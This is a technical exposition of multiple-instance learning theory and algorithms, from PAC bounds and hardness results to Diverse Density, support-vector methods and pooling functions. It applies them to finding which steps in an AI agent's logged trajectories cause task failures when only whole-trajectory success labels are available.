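The table shows what this means for the server example. The target is a limit $N$ that misjudges at most 1% of all steps, with 95% probability. The learned limit can only be too low, and it misses the target if no step labelled good comes from the 1% of steps just below the true limit. Each draw supplies such a step with probability $0.01(1-\eta)$, so the chance that $m$ draws all fail to do so is

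$$(1 - 0.01(1-\eta))^m$$

The second-to-last column gives the smallest $m$ that brings this below 5%. The last column is for a learner that uses every step of each successful trajectory.

| Steps per trajectory | Trajectories that fail | Clean steps labelled bad | Share of "bad" labels that are right | Trajectories needed, one step from each | Trajectories needed, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
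| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 12.5% | 474 | 49 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 5.4% | about 3,700 | 94 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 5.0% | about 48,000 | 774 |
| 200 | 99.996% | 99.996% | 5.0% | about 8.1 million | about 97,000 |

Using all the steps is allowed here because a success clears every step in it, even if the steps are not independent. It also reduces the disadvantage of longer trajectories at first, since a long success clears more steps than a short one. The number in the last column is lowest, at 42, for trajectories of about 18 steps. Beyond that length, the growing rarity of successes outweighs the extra steps each one clears. The 774 trajectories of 100 steps contain only four or five successes on average.

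For other concept classes, Doran and Ray give a bound that follows from Simon's work. The number of single labelled steps needed is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\eta)}\left(V \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\eta)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the error and the failure probability from PAC learning, with the error measured as a share of steps. $V$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of steps that its rules can label in every possible way. In the server example, $V$ is 1. The factor $1/(1-\eta)$ is 1.6 for 10 steps and about 160 for 100 steps, and it grows exponentially with the number of steps if the fault rate is fixed.

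A learner that ignores the noise also fails on long trajectories. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels tends to predict whichever label is more common among similar steps. This works for trajectories of up to 14 steps, because most clean steps are labelled good. From 15 steps on, most clean steps are labelled bad, so the classifier flags every step. Doran and Ray point out that ranking steps by how often similar ones are labelled bad would still put the faulty ones first, because faulty steps are always labelled bad. But at 100 steps, clean steps are labelled bad 99.4% of the time, and the learner would have to distinguish that rate from 100%.

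All this assumes that the fault rate stays the same as tasks get longer. If an agent succeeds at 60% of its 100-step tasks, its fault rate must be about 0.5%, and clean steps are labelled bad about 40% of the time, much as in the ten-step case. The remaining difficulty is that faulty steps are rare. A rule that classifies every step as clean would be wrong on only 0.5% of steps, so a useful error target must be well below that.

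When the fault rate cannot be reduced, checking intermediate results can help. Suppose an engineer checks a 100-step task after every ten steps and restores a correct state before the next stage begins. Each stage then counts as a ten-step trajectory with its own label, so five attempts at the full task would provide the 49 stages required according to the table.

### Rectangles, and what the error rate measures

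The early theory concentrated on axis-parallel rectangles, which Dietterich and colleagues used for molecules. In a trajectory, each step is described by $d$ numbers, such as its running time, the memory it uses and the number of files it changes. A step is faulty if each number lies within its own range, so the faulty steps are the ones inside a box in $d$ dimensions.

Long and Tan (1998), in *PAC Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles with Respect to Product Distributions from Multiple-Instance Examples*, gave the first algorithm for this problem with a guarantee. They also had to assume that the $d$ numbers describing a step are independent of one another, so that knowing a command's running time would not help predict its memory use. The algorithm's running time is polynomial but enormous, on the order of $d^5 r^{12}/\varepsilon^{20}$ times a logarithmic factor. For a single feature, 10 steps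 and an error of 5%, this is about $10^{38}$ before the logarithmic factor. Auer, Long and Srinivasan (1997), in *Approximating hyper-rectangles*, removed the assumption that the numbers within a step are independent and greatly improved the bounds.

Blum and Kalai then reduced the number of trajectories by roughly another factor of $r$, to

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d^2 r}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors as well as constants. As before, $d$ is the number of features and $r$ the number of steps per trajectory, but $\varepsilon$ is now the share of whole trajectories that the rule may predict wrongly. With 5 features, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the fraction equals 100,000. The fraction is more useful for showing how the bound grows than for predicting an actual number. Doubling $d$ quadruples it, and doubling $r$ doubles it.

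To get this result, Blum and Kalai replaced the random draws with a more efficient reduction that uses statistics of the whole sample instead of individual labelled steps. Auer (1998), in *On Learning from Ambiguous Information*, combined their techniques with those of the 1997 paper in an algorithm that shows how such statistics can work. The algorithm first estimates the share of all steps that are clean. Since a trajectory succeeds only if all $r$ of its independent steps are clean, this share is the $r$-th root of the success rate. In the ten-step example, $0.599^{1/10} = 0.95$, so the algorithm recovers the 5% fault rate without knowing which steps are faulty.

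The next calculation separates the faulty steps from the clean ones by subtraction. For any property $A$ of a step,

$$\Pr(A \text{ and faulty}) = \Pr(A) - \Pr(\text{clean}) \cdot \Pr(A \mid \text{clean})$$

We can estimate the last probability from successful trajectories, where every step is clean. Suppose 6% of all steps write outside the project folder, but only 2% of steps in successful trajectories do. Then $0.06 - 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.041$, so 4.1% of all steps are faulty and write outside the folder, which is 82% of the faulty steps.

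Auer's algorithm applies this to properties of the form "feature $i$ is greater than $t$". As $t$ rises, the estimated share of faulty steps above $t$ falls, and the algorithm sets the upper edge of the box for that feature where the share nearly reaches zero. For simplicity, Auer assumes every range starts at zero. The algorithm is fast, but the proof uses a constant of more than 10,000 in front of $d^2 r/\varepsilon^2$, which Auer did not try to optimise.

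These bounds grow only in proportion to $r$, even though the number of trajectories in the table grows exponentially, because the bounds concern accuracy on whole trajectories. If successes are rare enough compared with $\varepsilon$, Auer's algorithm classifies every possible step as faulty. At 100 steps and a 5% fault rate, this rule predicts 99.4% of trajectories correctly, which meets a target of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but it misclassifies 95% of the steps.

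Doing better than always predicting failure would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.6%. Going from 10 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ to 100 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ multiplies the bound by 1,000.

### Whether an agent's steps are independent

An agent's steps are not independent in the theorem's sense. The agent reads an error message because a command failed, then tries a different command because of what the message contained. Trajectories also do not all draw their steps from the same distribution, since booking a flight and repairing a program require different steps. Sabato and Tishby, in *Homogeneous Multi-Instance Learning with Arbitrary Dependence*, question the theorem's practical relevance because the instances in a bag are not even approximately independent in almost all applications. Doran and Ray note that, for drugs, the theorem would require different molecules to share the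 same shapes.

Part of the reduction still holds, however strongly the steps within a trajectory affect one another. If the trajectories are independent, steps drawn one from each are independent too, and faulty steps are still always labelled bad. But clean steps are no longer labelled bad at a fixed rate $\eta$. In the ten-step example, the reduction requires every kind of clean step to be labelled bad 37% of the time, but an apology that the agent writes only after an irreparable mistake is labelled bad every time, just like a faulty step. Doran and Ray later proved that the rate may vary between clean steps if it stays below a limit less than 1, but the apology violates even this weaker condition.

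Dependence can also make learning easier. Suppose nine in ten trajectories of 100 steps are flawless, and in the tenth every step after the halfway point is faulty. The overall fault rate is 5%, as in the table, but 90% of trajectories succeed instead of 0.6%, and a clean step is labelled bad only about 5% of the time. However, estimating the fault rate from the 100th root of the success rate would now give 0.1%, nearly fifty times too low, and the subtraction that relies on this estimate would also be wrong.

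Engineers can check for such problems in their own logs. Under independence, the success rate falls geometrically with length. If tasks of 10 steps succeed 60% of the time, tasks of 20 steps with the same mix of steps should succeed 36% of the time, and tasks of 100 steps only 0.6%. A much slower decline suggests that faults cluster in a few trajectories. Engineers can also take several kinds of step known to be harmless and, among trajectories of the same length, compare the share of each kind's occurrences that fall in failed trajectories. Large differences mean that the noise rate is not fixed.

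Adding context to each step, as recommended in the first section to make the step's label well defined, takes the data further from the independence that the theorem assumes. If every instance includes the history so far, neighbouring instances share most of their content.

The assumption is most plausible for batches of unrelated jobs. An agent might sort 100 randomly chosen emails, handling each without memory of the others, while the checker reports only whether the whole batch was right. Each email is then close to an independent draw. At a 5% error rate, only about one batch in 170 would be free of mistakes, so splitting the emails into batches of ten or twenty would make the mistakes much easier to find.

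## Steps that depend on one another: predicting failure without finding the fault

Blum and Kalai's theorem does not cover agents whose steps influence one another. Sabato and Tishby analysed a more general case, in which trajectories are independent but the steps within each may depend on one another in any way. They proved that learning to predict failure takes only slightly more trajectories when the trajectories are longer. Their guarantees apply only to trajectory labels, so a rule can meet them while flagging the wrong steps.

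### Trajectory length and the amount of data

The result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension from the previous section, which measures the flexibility of a class of rules by the size of the largest set of steps that the class can label in every possible way, or "shatter". The server rules have dimension 1, because no time limit can flag the shorter of two commands and clear the longer one. Flexibility matters because a class that could reproduce any labels would fit every log, so a good fit would not be evidence for the rule.

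A rule for steps is also a rule for trajectories, since it predicts failure whenever it flags at least one step. We can therefore ask how many trajectories the same class can shatter. If $V$ is the VC dimension for steps, Sabato and Tishby proved that the dimension $V_r$ for trajectories of up to $r$ steps satisfies

$$V_r \leq \max\{16,\ 2V \log_2(2er)\}$$

The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to $V_r$. It therefore grows at most in proportion to the VC dimension $V$ of the step rules and only with the logarithm of the length. For the boxes from the previous section, $V$ is twice the number of features. With five features, the bound on $V_r$ is 115 for 10 steps, 182 for 100 steps and 248 for 1,000 steps, so it slightly more than doubles when trajectories become a hundred times longer.

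The proof works by counting labellings. If two rules disagree about a trajectory, they must disagree about at least one of its steps, so a class cannot label a set of trajectories in more ways than it can label all the steps in them. By Sauer's lemma, a class of dimension $V$ can label $n$ steps in at most $(en/V)^V$ ways, which for large $n$ is far fewer than the $2^n$ possible labellings. For example, 100 trajectories of 10 steps contain 1,000 steps, and five-feature boxes can label these in fewer than $2^{81}$ ways. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 trajectories, so the boxes cannot shatter them. Making each trajectory ten times longer multiplies the limit by $10^{10}$, or about $2^{33}$, but adding a few dozen trajectories offsets this.

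This argument does not use the standard assumption. The bound holds for any fixed rule for turning step labels into a trajectory label, such as "fails if at least three steps are faulty", as long as the learner knows the rule in advance.

For some classes, the logarithm is unavoidable. One example is a list of 64 step types, exactly one of which is faulty. No rule in this class flags two types, so $V = 1$. If each type has a different six-digit binary code, the first trajectory can contain the 32 types whose first digit is 1, the second trajectory those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each of the 64 possible patterns of success and failure across the six trajectories is then the code of some type, and marking that type faulty produces the pattern. The class therefore shatters six trajectories of 32 steps. Sabato and Tishby, and also Diochnos and colleagues, proved that for halfspaces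 $V_r$ grows as the number of features times the logarithm of the trajectory length. For the server rules, $V_r$ stays at 1 whatever the length, because a trajectory fails if its longest command exceeds the limit.

### An algorithm that predicts failure

These bounds describe how much data is enough for a learner with unlimited computing time. Sabato and Tishby also give an algorithm, which makes repeated use of an ordinary learner for single steps:

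1. Give every step the label of its trajectory, and count each step from a success $r$ times as heavily as a step from a failure.
2. Pass the weighted steps to the ordinary learner, which returns a rule for steps.
3. Use this rule to predict the trajectory labels. If always predicting failure would do better, keep that instead.
4. Increase the weight of the trajectories that the rules so far predict badly, and repeat.
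5. Combine the rules from all the rounds into a weighted vote on whether a trajectory fails.

The weights differ because a single false alarm makes a rule misclassify a successful trajectory, but the rule can miss most of the faulty steps in a failed trajectory and still predict the failure.

This kind of repetition is called boosting, and each round only has to produce a rule slightly better than chance. If some rule in the class predicts every trajectory correctly, each round for trajectories of 10 steps produces a rule that is right on at least 51.3% of them by weight. A vote among these rules then predicts accurately. The proof uses $32(2r-1)^2 \ln m$ rounds for $m$ trajectories of $r$ steps. With 1,000 trajectories, that is about 80,000 rounds for 10 steps and 8.8 million for 100 steps.

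The algorithm's guarantee also requires much more data than the bound on $V_r$ suggests. For a fixed error, the number of trajectories needed grows roughly as $r^2 \ln r$, so going from 10 to 100 steps multiplies it by about 200. The logarithmic growth holds only if computing time is unlimited.

The ordinary learner must handle one-sided errors in any pattern. Unlike in Blum and Kalai's reduction, some clean steps may be labelled "bad" every time and others never. The learner must do almost as well as the best rule that flags no step from a successful trajectory. Sabato and Tishby note that an existing learner for halfspaces with a soft boundary does this, though its running time rises steeply as the boundary sharpens.

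*Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers* describes efficient algorithms for a related case, in which the rule for steps is a smooth curve or a halfspace with no steps close to its boundary. If the trajectory label depends on the average of the step labels, the amount of data needed does not depend on the trajectory's length. These algorithms, too, predict labels for whole trajectories.

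### Why boxes become hard

No efficient algorithm of this kind is likely to exist for every class. Auer and colleagues showed that boxes are hard to learn when steps depend on one another. They did this by relating boxes to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins clauses by "or", and each clause joins several conditions by "and", for example "the disk is full and logging is on, or the network is down and the cache is empty".

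The reduction that Doran and Ray describe turns each setting of the formula's variables into a trajectory with one step per clause. A step is faulty if the setting satisfies its clause. The trajectory therefore fails exactly when the setting makes the formula true, so learning to predict failure amounts to learning the formula. One box can represent all the clauses if each clause has its own group of features. In the step for a given clause, that clause's group holds the setting of the variables, and every other group holds neutral values that lie inside any possible range.

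Sabato and Tishby explain that an algorithm that learned such boxes in time polynomial in both the number of features and the number of steps would also learn DNF formulas in polynomial time. If the learner must express its answer as a DNF formula, this is possible only if RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few computer scientists expect. When Sabato and Tishby wrote, it was still unknown whether DNF formulas could be learned efficiently if the learner may use any kind of prediction rule. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, later gave evidence that this is hard too. They proved that if certain simple generators of random-looking numbers exist, no efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas whose number of clauses grows with the size of the problem, however slowly.

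The result concerns computing time and does not change the bounds on the amount of data. Efficient algorithms are still possible when the steps are independent, as Auer and others had shown, or when the number of features is fixed. With one feature and 10,000 recorded steps, a computer can try all of the roughly 50 million ranges that begin and end at a recorded value. Each further feature multiplies the number of candidates by 50 million, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. The result does not contradict Sabato and Tishby's algorithm either, because there is no known ordinary learner for boxes that tolerates arbitrary one-sided errors and stays efficient as the number of features grows.

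Finding a halfspace that fits the log remains hard even when trajectories are short. The NP-completeness proof by Diochnos and colleagues starts from a logic puzzle in which each clause requires at least one of three settings, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true". Each setting becomes a step, and each clause becomes a failed trajectory of up to three steps, at least one of which the halfspace must flag. Opposite settings, such as "A is true" and "A is false", become steps at mirror-image positions. One successful trajectory, whose only step is at the midpoint, prevents the halfspace from flagging both. Any halfspace that fits this log therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

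### Correct predictions that blame the wrong step

In Sabato and Tishby's counterexample from the first section, every trajectory contains one faulty step and one clean step, so they all fail and we can't tell from the labels which step is faulty.

Adding successes does not necessarily help. Suppose half of an agent's attempts read a configuration file and delete a database, and all of these fail. The other half edit a file and run the tests, and all of these succeed. Each attempt has just two steps. If deleting is the only faulty type, three rival rules perform as follows:

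| Rule | Trajectories predicted wrongly | Steps labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting is faulty | 0% | 0% |
| Deleting and reading are both faulty | 0% | 25% |
| Reading is faulty | 0% | 50% |

All three satisfy Sabato and Tishby's guarantee perfectly. The successful trajectories show that editing and testing are harmless, but contain neither type in question.

A learner trained only on trajectory labels can also miss real faults. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) points out that such a classifier can get a bag right by recognising a single easy positive instance, after which it gets little training signal to improve. Suppose an agent sometimes publishes a password, but only in attempts that also delete a database. A classifier that recognises deletions predicts every failure, so learning to flag the password as well would not make its trajectory predictions more accurate.

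### Recovering the steps

Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, found a condition under which step labels can be recovered even when the steps depend on one another. In a 2016 paper, they extended the theory and tested it on more data.

They treat a bag as a probability distribution over instances instead of a fixed set. This suits molecules, which spend more time in low-energy shapes than in others. A recorded trajectory fits the same model if each of its steps is equally likely to be drawn. The data then come from drawing a trajectory and then drawing one step from it. This is the sampling Blum and Kalai used, without their assumption that all steps are drawn independently from one distribution.

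The model has two main conditions. A faulty step never comes from a successful trajectory, and every clean step $x$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{the trajectory succeeds} \mid \text{the step drawn from it is } x) \geq \gamma$$

for some fixed $\gamma$ above zero. This is the coverage condition with a minimum rate added. For a finite list of step types the addition makes no difference, because some clean type always has the lowest rate. With infinitely many possible steps, each clean step could have some chance of appearing in a success while the chances came arbitrarily close to zero, and no amount of data would then be enough for all cases.

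If both conditions hold, Doran and Ray's theorem guarantees a rule that mislabels at most a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number of trajectories of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}\left(V \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

with one step drawn from each. This is the formula from the previous section with $\gamma$ in place of $1-\eta$. The difference is that clean steps may now get the label "bad" at different rates, as long as no rate exceeds $1-\gamma$. The learner again uses minimum one-sided disagreement, which clears every step labelled good and flags as many of the others as the class of rules allows.

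In the server example, it takes about $300/\gamma$ trajectories to have a 95% chance of reaching 99% accuracy on steps, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of commands just below the limit that come from successful trajectories. If $\gamma$ is 63%, as it was with 10 independent steps, the number is about 475. If the agent mostly uses such long commands in difficult tasks, and $\gamma$ is only 5%, the number is about 6,000. How often other commands come from successful trajectories doesn't affect the number in this example.

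If we assume coverage, meaning that every clean step appears in some successes, then publishing the password must also be a fault, because it never appears in a success. The rule that treats it as harmless still predicts the trajectory labels, but it contradicts this assumption. A learner that flags as many steps as it can will therefore find the fault, while a learner that only predicts trajectory labels may never find it.

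The theorem can hold even if a failed trajectory contains no faulty step. If network outages ruin a fifth of all attempts at random, this only reduces $\gamma$ by a fifth. The theorem also holds when an agent changes its working directory and then deletes everything in it, provided that each of the two steps also occurs in successful trajectories. The learner will correctly label both steps as clean, but it cannot explain the failure. For predicting whether a trajectory fails, Doran and Ray also require faulty steps to make up at least some minimum share of every failed trajectory.

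Accurate step labels also lead to accurate trajectory predictions. If a rule mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, it mislabels at most a share $r\varepsilon$ of trajectories that are $r$ steps long. To keep the trajectory error below 5% at 100 steps, a learner relying on this bound needs a step error below 0.05%. The data this approach needs grows slightly faster than in proportion to trajectory length, whereas the data needed to learn trajectory labels directly grows logarithmically.

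The theorem limits the number of trajectories, not the computing time, so it does not contradict the hardness results. Minimum one-sided disagreement can itself be computationally hard. Doran and Ray also note that the reductions behind the hardness results break the coverage condition. In the DNF reduction, suppose a setting of the variables satisfies the first clause but not the second. The step for the second clause is then clean, but it occurs only in a trajectory that also contains the faulty step for the first. The logic puzzle for halfspaces likewise places clean steps only in failed trajectories. In 2014 Doran and Ray conjectured that the general problem is hard because coverage is missing, though they allowed that some classes might stay hard even with coverage.

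### Ranking steps with an ordinary classifier

An engineer debugging an agent may need only a list of steps with the most suspicious first, rather than a verdict on each one. An ordinary classifier can produce this list. Each step is given the label of its trajectory, and the classifier is trained to estimate how often a step like it is labelled "bad". The true rate is 1 for a faulty step and at most $1-\gamma$ for a clean one. If every estimate is within $\gamma/2$ of the true rate, no clean step scores higher than a faulty one.

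Turning the scores into verdicts requires a cut-off. $1-\gamma/2$ would work, but the engineer usually doesn't know $\gamma$. The standard cut-off of 0.5 flags every clean step whose occurrences come mostly from failures.

Doran and Ray measure the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random faulty step scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They prove that ordinary training can bring the AUC to within $\varepsilon$ of 1. Their bound on the number of examples is of the order of $1/(\varepsilon\gamma p)^4$, times factors like those in the theorem above, where $p$ is the smaller of the shares of faulty and clean steps. Halving $\gamma$ raises the bound at least sixteenfold, and rare faults also raise it.

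In the 2014 paper, Doran and Ray used artificial data to illustrate that a classifier can rank instances well but label them poorly. About half of the instances were positive, and 90% of the negative ones were wrongly labelled positive, so $\gamma$ was 0.1. With enough examples, a standard classifier reached an AUC of 0.95, but its accuracy never exceeded 50.2%, about what it would get by labelling every instance positive.

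The 2016 experiments used 55 real data sets of molecules, images, texts and recordings of birdsong, 45 of which had instance labels for checking the results. Doran and Ray compared a standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, with four versions designed for multiple-instance learning. The standard version gave each instance the label of its bag. It used all the instances in each bag, instead of the one per bag used in the theorem, so its examples were somewhat correlated.

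For ranking instances, the standard classifier had the best average position of the five methods and the highest AUC on 21 of the 45 data sets. For ranking bags, it came slightly behind the best specialised methods, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did well even on the two musk data sets, with AUCs of 0.922 and 0.897 for whole molecules. Dietterich and colleagues had found that methods of this kind predicted musk poorly, but they measured accuracy instead of ranking.

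The averages hide some bad failures. On one collection of newsgroup posts, the standard classifier's AUC for instances was 0.454, worse than random, while the best specialised method reached 0.940. On another collection, the figures were 0.573 and 0.914. An engineer without step labels would have had no direct way to notice these failures.

Doran and Ray take the generally good results as support for the coverage condition in these fields. The support is only indirect, because the experiments did not measure $\gamma$. In one group of image data sets, coverage was likely from the outset because the photographs showed different objects against the same backgrounds, so each background appeared in both positive and negative bags. Coverage is much less certain for agents, because they choose their steps to suit the task.

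### Whether agents satisfy the coverage condition

A hypothetical coding agent spends 95% of its attempts on bug fixes and completes 90% of those. The other 5% are database migrations, which it never completes because it always applies the changes in the wrong order. It reads the migration guide at the start of every migration and at no other time. Reading the guide is harmless, but it occurs only in failed trajectories, so $\gamma$ is zero even though the agent succeeds in about 86% of all attempts.

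More logs of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Every log in which the agent reads the guide or applies the changes in the wrong order is a failure, so a ranking by failure rate ties the two steps for first place. Minimum one-sided disagreement flags both if the class of rules allows it. An engineer who trusted the result might take the guide away from the agent, which could make the migrations worse.

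Good average accuracy can hide such a mistake. If every attempt has 20 steps, reading the guide makes up only 0.25% of all steps, so wrongly flagging it barely affects the overall error. But the mistake occurs on the one kind of task that always fails, where the engineer most needs a diagnosis.

If the agent completed even 1% of its migrations, coverage would hold for reading the guide. At that rate, 299 migrations would give a 95% chance of at least one success, and one success would be enough to clear that step if the success labels are reliable. Splitting the results by kind of task is therefore a useful first check, because an overall success rate can't show whether some steps occur only in tasks that always fail.

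Trajectory labels alone cannot confirm that coverage holds, because neither a faulty step nor an uncovered clean step ever appears in a successful trajectory, so the two look the same in the log. The engineer can check whether step types known to be harmless are covered, but this proves nothing about the doubtful ones. Coverage is not always necessary, though, because if the class of rules is narrow enough, a learner can clear a step that never appears in a successful trajectory. Under the server rule, for example, a learner can clear every command shorter than one already cleared.

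Adding context to steps makes coverage harder to achieve. If an instance is the whole history up to some point, coverage requires every clean history to lead to success at least some of the time. An agent may make no mistake in the first half of a task it cannot finish, and that half will then appear only in failures.

The most direct remedy is to create the missing successes. In the migration example, the engineer could have the agent read the guide before some ordinary bug fixes. If these succeed at the usual rate, reading the guide is not faulty in that setting. Or a person or a more capable agent could complete some migrations after reading it. But these migrations can mislead the learner if the helper repairs mistakes that the original agent would leave alone. A step that ruins the original agent's attempts would then appear in a success, and the learner would wrongly treat it as harmless.

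## General-purpose algorithms and what they guarantee about single steps

Minimum one-sided disagreement, the method behind Doran and Ray's theorem, can be too slow to compute. Most algorithms used on bags instead start from a guess and improve it over repeated rounds. They suit many kinds of data, and most can score every step, but few have a proof that the scores are right.

### Diverse Density

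Maron and Lozano-Pérez introduced Diverse Density, one of the earliest general-purpose algorithms, in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*. It treats each step as a point whose coordinates are its features, and assumes that the faulty steps lie around a single unknown point. A good candidate for that point is close to at least one step from every failed trajectory and far from every step in the successful ones. Because the algorithm scores a point by its closeness to many different failures, a command repeated a thousand times in one failure counts for little more than a command used once.

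The probability that a step $s$ matches a candidate point $x$ falls with the distance between them, as $\exp(-\lVert s - x \rVert^2)$. A failed trajectory fits the candidate unless all of its steps miss, which has probability

$$1 - \prod_t \left(1 - \Pr(s_t \text{ matches } x)\right)$$

This formula is called the noisy-or. A successful trajectory fits if every step misses, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities of missing. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities for all trajectories and searches for the point that maximizes the result.

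Suppose the only feature is running time in minutes. One failed trajectory has steps of 1.0 and 4.0 minutes, another has steps of 2.5 and 4.2, and a successful one has steps of 1.1 and 2.4. For a candidate of 4.1 minutes, the probabilities for the three trajectories are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.94, which multiply to about 0.93. A candidate of 1.0 exactly matches a step in the first failure, but it isn't close to either step in the second and is almost the same as a step in the success, so its product is only 0.0009.

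With many features, the product has many local peaks. The algorithm therefore climbs uphill, adjusting the weight of each feature, from every step of every failed trajectory, since one of those steps is likely to be near the highest peak. Maron and Lozano-Pérez tested the idea on ten bags, each with 50 random points in a large square. A bag was positive if any point fell in a small central square covering 0.25% of the area. Counting nearby points from positive bags and subtracting those from negative bags did not reveal the small square, but the highest peak of Diverse Density was inside it. They add that a chance cluster elsewhere could have produced a higher peak, though more bags make this less likely.

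For agents, the main limitation is that the formula uses a single point. If half the failures come from deleted files and half from leaked passwords, no point is close to a step from every failure. The formula can be extended to two or more points, but someone has to choose how many.

*EM-DD* (Zhang and Goldman, 2001) makes the search faster by alternating between two operations. It picks the step in each trajectory that best matches the current candidate, then moves the candidate to fit only those steps. If every round must improve the fit, the algorithm eventually stops, because there are only finitely many ways to choose one step per trajectory, but it can stop with the wrong steps chosen.

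EM-DD ran over 100 times faster than Diverse Density on the larger musk data set. Zhang and Goldman reported accuracies of 96.8% and 96.0% on the two sets, compared with 88.9% and 82.5% for Diverse Density. But Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann (2002), in *Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning*, noticed that the published procedure seemed to use the test data to choose among several runs. After correcting this, they obtained 84.8% and 84.9%. All these accuracies are for whole molecules, not single shapes.

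### Alternating support-vector methods

A support vector machine separates two groups of points with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Andrews and colleagues adapted it to bags in two ways. Their mi-SVM guesses a label for every step:

1. Mark every step from a failed trajectory as faulty and every step from a successful one as clean.
2. Fit a support vector machine to these labels.
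3. Relabel the steps of failed trajectories according to their side of the boundary. If a failed trajectory has no faulty step left, mark its highest-scoring step as faulty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The other method, MI-SVM, represents each failed trajectory by a single point, initially the average of its steps. After fitting the boundary, the algorithm replaces the average with the highest-scoring step, called the witness. It then refits the boundary and reselects the witnesses until they stop changing. The other steps of failed trajectories then have no influence on the boundary.

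The two methods can give different diagnoses for the agent that publishes a password only in attempts that also delete a database. If both actions look different from anything in a successful trajectory, mi-SVM labels both as faulty at the start, and nothing in the data leads it to change either label. MI-SVM may choose the deletion as its witness every time and never learn that publishing the password is faulty. Andrews and colleagues accordingly recommend mi-SVM for classifying instances. But mi-SVM would also keep labelling the harmless migration guide from the previous section as faulty, since the agent reads it only before migrations that fail. Because mi-SVM starts by labelling the steps in failed trajectories as faulty, it can correct the labels of harmless steps only if the coverage condition holds.

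Neither method is guaranteed to find the best labelling. Andrews and colleagues saw signs that both could get stuck in solutions that no small change would improve. The approach remains in use. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a multiple-instance support vector machine, uses it to relabel the instances in positive bags, and then trains an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled instances.

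### How pooling shares the blame

A neural network for bags needs a pooling function, which combines what it computes for each step into one prediction for the trajectory. Noisy-or is one such function, and it also shows how a failure should change our estimate of whether each step was bad.

Suppose a network gives three steps fault probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, and treats the faults as independent. The probability that all three steps are clean is $0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.304$, so the predicted probability of failure is 0.696. Now the trajectory fails. Since a faulty step always causes failure, Bayes' rule reduces to a division:

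$$\Pr(s_t \text{ is faulty} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p_t}{0.696}$$

The three probabilities rise to 0.07, 0.29 and 0.86. They add up to more than 1 because a trajectory can contain several faulty steps.

Networks usually compute a probability from a raw score that can be any number. In training with the usual logarithmic loss, a failure pushes up each step's raw score in proportion to the difference between the step's new and old probabilities, here about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.26. The table compares this with maximum pooling, which takes the highest step probability as the predicted probability of failure, and average pooling, which takes the mean.

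| Fault probability before the failure | Push under noisy-or | Push under maximum pooling | Push under average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Predicted probability of failure* | *0.70* | *0.60* | *0.28* |

The most suspicious step receives 54% of the total push under average pooling, 71% under the noisy-or and all of it under maximum pooling. Maximum pooling can therefore keep reinforcing an early wrong guess. It also learns slowly from successes, because a success means that no step was bad, but maximum pooling lowers only the highest score.

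Average pooling does not fit the standard assumption. If one step in ten is faulty and the network labels all ten correctly, the average is 0.1, so the network predicts success. Training on failures then raises the scores of clean steps too. The noisy-or fits the assumption better but is sensitive to trajectory length. A hundred steps with a fault probability of 1% each give a predicted failure probability of 63%.

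All three rules combine predictions for single steps. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) distinguishes this design from networks that first combine the features of all instances and then classify the result. Attention pooling usually takes the second form. The network computes a weight $a_t$ for each step, with the weights adding up to 1, and applies its classifier $c$ to the weighted sum of the feature vectors $h_t$. Conjunctive pooling classifies each step first and then takes the weighted sum of the predictions:

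$$\text{attention: } c\Big(\sum_t a_t h_t\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{conjunctive: } \sum_t a_t\, c(h_t)$$

An attention weight does not give the probability that a step is faulty, because the weights add up to 1 even in a flawless trajectory, so some step always gets the largest. A high weight may also mark a step as strong evidence of success. Applying the classifier $c$ to a single step is no more reliable, because $c$ was trained only on mixtures of steps. Conjunctive pooling at least trains $c$ on the features of single steps.

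### Raff and Holt's tests

Under the standard assumption, adding a step to a trajectory can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular networks satisfy this constraint. They chose five designs on which many others were based: the attention pooling network described above, a transformer (TransMIL), a graph network (GNN-MIL), MI-Net, and a Hopfield network (a kind of associative memory).

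The experiment used artificial bags of 16-dimensional points. In the training data, every positive bag contained between one and four points that made it positive, and every negative bag contained an easily recognised point unrelated to the true rule. A network could therefore predict the training labels either by finding the positive points or by the shortcut of calling a bag positive unless it contained the easy point. In the test data, the easy point appeared only in the positive bags. This change reverses the predictions of a model that learned the shortcut but doesn't affect one that follows the standard assumption.

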